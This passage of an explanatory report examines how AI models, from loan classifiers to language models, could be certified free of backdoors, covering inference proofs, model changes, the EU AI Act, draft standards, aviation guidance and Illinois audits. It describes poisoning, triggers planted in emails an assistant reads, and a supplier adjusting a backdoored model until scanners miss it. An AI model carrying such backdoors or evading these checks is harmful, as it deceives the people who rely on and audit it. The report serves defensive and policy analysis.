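There is little evidence of adoption, and most of it comes from the early stages of these projects. In November 2023 the US Army asked for information about bills of materials for AI, but this request did not make them a requirement. Aguirre and Millet's tool needed a Microsoft cloud account and publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it as of July 2024. At that time, a project for tracing the origin of models didn't support graphics processors, on which nearly all large models are trained.

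If Snoogle runs the model on its own servers and the bank sees only the answers, hashing a file doesn't help, because the bank can't tell whether Snoogle uses that file. Snoogle's servers could attest to what they are running, or Snoogle could supply proofs of inference. In *NanoZK* (2026), the server proves each layer of a language model separately and uses hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. The client checks that the weights match the announced model. Each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes, and many machines can produce the proofs in parallel. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, other recent systems prove a whole generated text at once instead of starting again for every token.

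To save money, the bank could demand proofs for a random 1% of decisions. It would soon notice if Snoogle had replaced the model permanently. But if Snoogle used another model for one fraudulent application, the bank would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

### What later changes do to a certificate

Few organisations use a model exactly as they received it. The table shows what happens to three kinds of evidence when they change it.

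| Change | Signature on the original file | Record of how the model was made | Certificate of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different server, same file | Still matches | Still valid | Valid if the arithmetic is the same |
| Quantization | No longer matches | Valid if someone repeats the conversion | Needs a new proof or a sufficient margin |
| Fine-tuning | No longer matches | Needs a record of the new training | Needs a new check |
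| Adapter | Still matches the base model | Needs a record for the adapter | Needs a new check for each combination |
| Tools | Still matches | Still valid | Depends on the inputs and outputs it covers |

Quantization rounds the weights, which can change a model's decisions. Suppose a classifier multiplies 20 numbers, each between −10 and 10, by its weights and adds the results to get a score. Rounding to the nearest hundredth changes each weight by at most 0.005, so the score changes by at most 20 × 10 × 0.005 = 1. If the original certificate proves that the score for a forbidden loan is at most −1.5, the quantized model still refuses it. If the proved limit is −0.5, the bank needs a new proof. In deeper networks, errors can grow from layer to layer, so running the verifier on the quantized model is usually simpler.

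Comparing the original and rounded models on ordinary applications is not enough, because Snoogle knows how the bank will round the weights and could choose them so that rounding makes the model worse on a few rare inputs. The record of training is easier to preserve. Rounding follows a fixed rule, so the bank can repeat it from the signed original and check that it produces an identical rounded model.

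The same problem can affect a certificate before anyone changes the model. Liang and colleagues' proofs apply to a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers. If Snoogle serves the original version, the proved score is for a slightly different model from the one it serves.

Fine-tuning can change any weight, so a proof or scan of the old weights doesn't apply to the fine-tuned model, even if the new data are harmless. One kind of backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* became much more effective during later training, so a scan before fine-tuning could have missed it.

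An adapter is easy to overlook because it changes what the model does without changing the base model's file, so the file's signature still matches. Two adapters can also be safe separately and unsafe together. Suppose a classifier scores loans with a weighted sum and approves any loan that scores above 0. A forbidden loan scores −3, and each of two adapters adds 2. Either adapter alone raises the score to −1, so the classifier still refuses the loan, but both together raise it to 1, and the classifier approves it. A certificate therefore has to name the base model, every adapter in use, and the strength at which each one is applied.

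Connecting a language model to tools doesn't change its weights, so a guarantee that covers every possible input still holds. But a guarantee that covers only a limited set of prompts may no longer be useful. For example, if the bank's payment assistant starts reading customers' emails, outsiders can write part of its input and could include a trigger. The bank then has to extend the certificate to cover such emails or keep them from reaching the model.

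New tools also give a model new ways to do harm, which existing rules may not cover. The bank's two rules for its payment assistant cover paying new accounts and sending customer records. If the bank then lets the assistant change customers' credit limits, neither rule applies. The bank needs to add a rule for credit limits and either check the model against it or make the software that changes the limits enforce it.

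## Certification in standards, audits and law

If Snoogle delivers the loan classifier with an official certificate, the certificate might cover Snoogle's organisation, the process that produced the classifier, the classifier's measured performance, or the absence of an implanted behaviour. The table shows what five schemes assess. None of them certifies that a model contains no implanted behaviour.

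| Scheme | What it assesses | Who assesses it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certification body | In use |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring | Process, documentation and performance | The supplier | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU aviation guidance | Process, and performance under stated conditions | The aviation authority | Guidance, with rules proposed |
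| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with safety duties | An independent auditor | Audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls | An outside auditor | Voluntary |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Snoogle could hold a valid certificate and still deliver a classifier with a backdoor, because the certificate doesn't cover individual models. Good management does make some attacks harder. If two people have to approve every change to the training data, one dishonest employee can't easily poison it, but this doesn't help the bank if Snoogle's managers are part of the fraud.

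### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Snoogle is the "provider" of such a system and the bank is its "deployer". *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires their instructions for use to state how accurate they are.

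The fifth paragraph requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). Snoogle must therefore take suitable measures, but it does not have to show that the finished classifier has no backdoor.

The same paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase fits an outsider who poisons either Snoogle's loan records or a base model that Snoogle downloads, but it doesn't obviously fit Snoogle itself, which needs no permission to change its own training. If the supplier were dishonest, the bank would probably have to rely more on its contract and fraud law than on this paragraph.

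In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in these provisions and in Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. They interpret robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance. Until someone uses it, a well-made backdoor causes no disruption that an ordinary test would measure.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, Snoogle does this itself:

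1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the classifier meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.
3. It checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the classifier in use match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

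No outside body examines the classifier at any of these steps. Independent bodies do assess some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. Authorities can later demand Snoogle's documentation and data, but until then, the CE marking on a loan classifier is only Snoogle's own statement that Snoogle complied.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the law moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

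### The draft standard on poisoning

Article 15 does not specify any tests, so harmonised standards must turn the Act's requirements into detailed procedures. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The standard for attacks on AI systems, *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted it for comment in May 2026 and forecast publication on 12 January 2027, almost eleven months before the duties on credit scoring begin.

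The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each with parts on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Its clause on "poisoning resistance testing" comes closest of any in these schemes to requiring a search for backdoors, but it takes up less than a page. The clause on adversarial examples is longer, with separate parts on choosing attacks, designing tests and deciding what the attacker is likely to know. In the edition from DIN (2026), the German standards body, the clause on threats specific to generative models also takes up less than a page.

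CEN-CENELEC state that the draft offers no guarantee against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft also defines cybersecurity in terms of malicious third parties, so, like the Act, it leaves a gap when the supplier is the attacker.

The draft is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. Such criteria are difficult to write for backdoors. For example, "the scanner finds no trigger" is objective, but Snoogle could meet it by adjusting a backdoored model until the scanner found nothing.

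### Aviation

Certification of learned components has advanced furthest in aviation, where every safety-related system already needs approval. In conventional aircraft software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, and reviewers question any code that does not trace to one. This is a good defence against implanted behaviour, but nobody can trace a network's individual weights to requirements this way. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledged in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

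EASA's substitute is "learning assurance". Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) quotes guidance in which the agency proposed to focus on whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and on how the applicant trains and verifies the model. The agency said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data that was not in its training set.

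The applicant declares the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational domain, and provides evidence that it performs safely and reliably there. For a system that guides landings by camera, the domain might include certain runways, distances and kinds of weather. The domain corresponds to the set X in a certificate. However, evidence of good average performance over the domain may not reveal a trigger that almost never occurs in normal flight, such as a particular mark beside a runway.

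EASA classifies systems by how much they do without a person. Level 0 covers automated information gathering and analysis with no link to decisions. EASA's technical guidance covers the other three levels.

| Level | Role of the system | Latest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | March 2024 |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | March 2024 |
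| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Draft, June 2026 |

The June draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August.

None of this guidance is binding. EASA describes it in the 2024 paper as neither definitive nor detailed, but allows its use in individual certification projects until formal rules exist. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

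Under the 2024 paper, applicants should identify the security risks of machine learning, including poisoning, document how they will reduce them, and verify that their measures work. EASA gives STRIP as an example of a check before the model enters service. STRIP blends a suspicious picture with many others and raises an alarm if the model's answer hardly changes, since a trigger may be forcing that answer.

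STRIP is a poor choice for this purpose because it tests an input rather than a model. Before the system enters service, the applicant has no pictures from an attacker to examine. The applicant could plant its own backdoor and check that STRIP recognises the trigger, but this would not show whether the model contained a backdoor that somebody else had planted.

The same paper states that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that an AI system's protection may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore recommends systems that fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds. Duplicating a function is one traditional way to do this, but EASA warns that it helps only if the duplicates make uncorrelated errors. Two networks trained on the same pictures may not meet that condition, because they often share natural triggers.

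The aerospace industry's own standard is late. Since 2019, a joint committee of the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on ED-324/ARP6983, which describes how to develop aircraft systems that use machine learning and how to provide assurance for them. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that the draft was open for comment in August 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

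The committee is preparing a separate report on the information security of AI systems, also due at the end of 2026, so ED-324 may leave much of the detail about poisoning to that report. The committee's analysis of the gaps that reinforcement learning would leave in the standard is due in June 2027.

### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois has passed the first US law that requires outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The law, SB 315, requires an annual audit of any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety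 Law* (2026). A company that made only loan classifiers would not be covered, but one that supplied a bank with a large language model might be.

Each large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address the assessment and reduction of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The summary does not mention backdoors or require a scan for them, though a developer could include one under cybersecurity.

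The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. If a developer's framework included a backdoor scan, an auditor could check that the developer had run it on every model. The auditor could confirm full compliance without determining whether the scan could find a well-hidden backdoor.

The audit report must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility and authority for carrying out the framework. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law does not otherwise define the term. The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, from which it may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A description of how the developer looks for backdoors is an obvious candidate for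 removal, since it would help attackers. A customer might therefore learn that the developer passed its audit but not what the auditor checked.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. If someone discovered a backdoor years later, investigators could see which checks the developer had claimed to make. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred.

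California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards. Registration could help a buyer avoid an auditor who depends on the supplier, but it would not give even an honest auditor a reliable test for backdoors.

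On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit because it is voluntary and so imposes no audit requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can accept compliance with federal laws, regulations or guidance that impose audit requirements at least as strict as its own.

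### Certifying before there is a reliable test

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have models tested before critical use, either by a certification body or by a dedicated red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. This recommendation is in tension with their conclusion that traditional detection is obsolete for the largest language models. They consider no single safeguard sufficient, however, so they also recommend careful choice of data, checks on a model's provenance, filters on its inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring.

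A certification body could improve on a buyer's own scan even with today's detectors. It could keep some of its detectors secret, as TrojAI's test team did with its test models, and limit how often a supplier may submit a model. Snoogle could not then keep adjusting its classifier until it passed. It could still try to hide the backdoor from every kind of detector it knew about, but this might make the backdoor less reliable, as it did in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment. Secrecy would not help against the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable.

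The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, sets a stricter condition. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association also holds that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding. By this standard, a large language model would fail today no matter how many scans it had passed.

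CEN-CENELEC accepts that techniques for securing AI are more mature for some types of system than for others, and prefers measures proportionate to the risk over waiting for complete ones. EASA also ties the evidence to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It suggests that software tools used by aviation organisations may need no special approval if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. The bank could apply the same rule by having a loan officer reassess every application without seeing the classifier's answer. That would make a backdoor almost harmless, but the classifier would save the bank very little work.

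Reuel and colleagues take no position on which governance proposals are desirable, but they warn that the technical tools to carry them out are often lacking. Their example is watermarking, which hides signals in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Policymakers took up the idea while it was unclear whether existing methods could achieve what they wanted. Reuel and colleagues list verifying a model's properties and verifiable audits among the unsolved problems, so a certificate against implanted behaviour could run into the same difficulty.

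The main danger of certifying early is false confidence, and its severity depends on how buyers use the certificate. Suppose a certification body's tests catch half of all backdoored models, and the bank's staff, who review large loans by hand, catch 80% of fraudulent approvals. Of 100 frauds that would succeed without any checks, the staff alone let 20 through. If the bank also requires a certificate, about 10 succeed, assuming the two checks fail independently. But if the bank stops the reviews because the classifier is certified, 50 succeed, leaving the bank worse off than before certificates existed.

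The legal benefits of a certificate make this mistake more tempting. Once the Official Journal cites the finished European standard, a supplier who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, even though the draft disclaims any guarantee. A bank manager looking for savings could then question whether staff still need to review the loan decisions of a classifier that is legally presumed secure.
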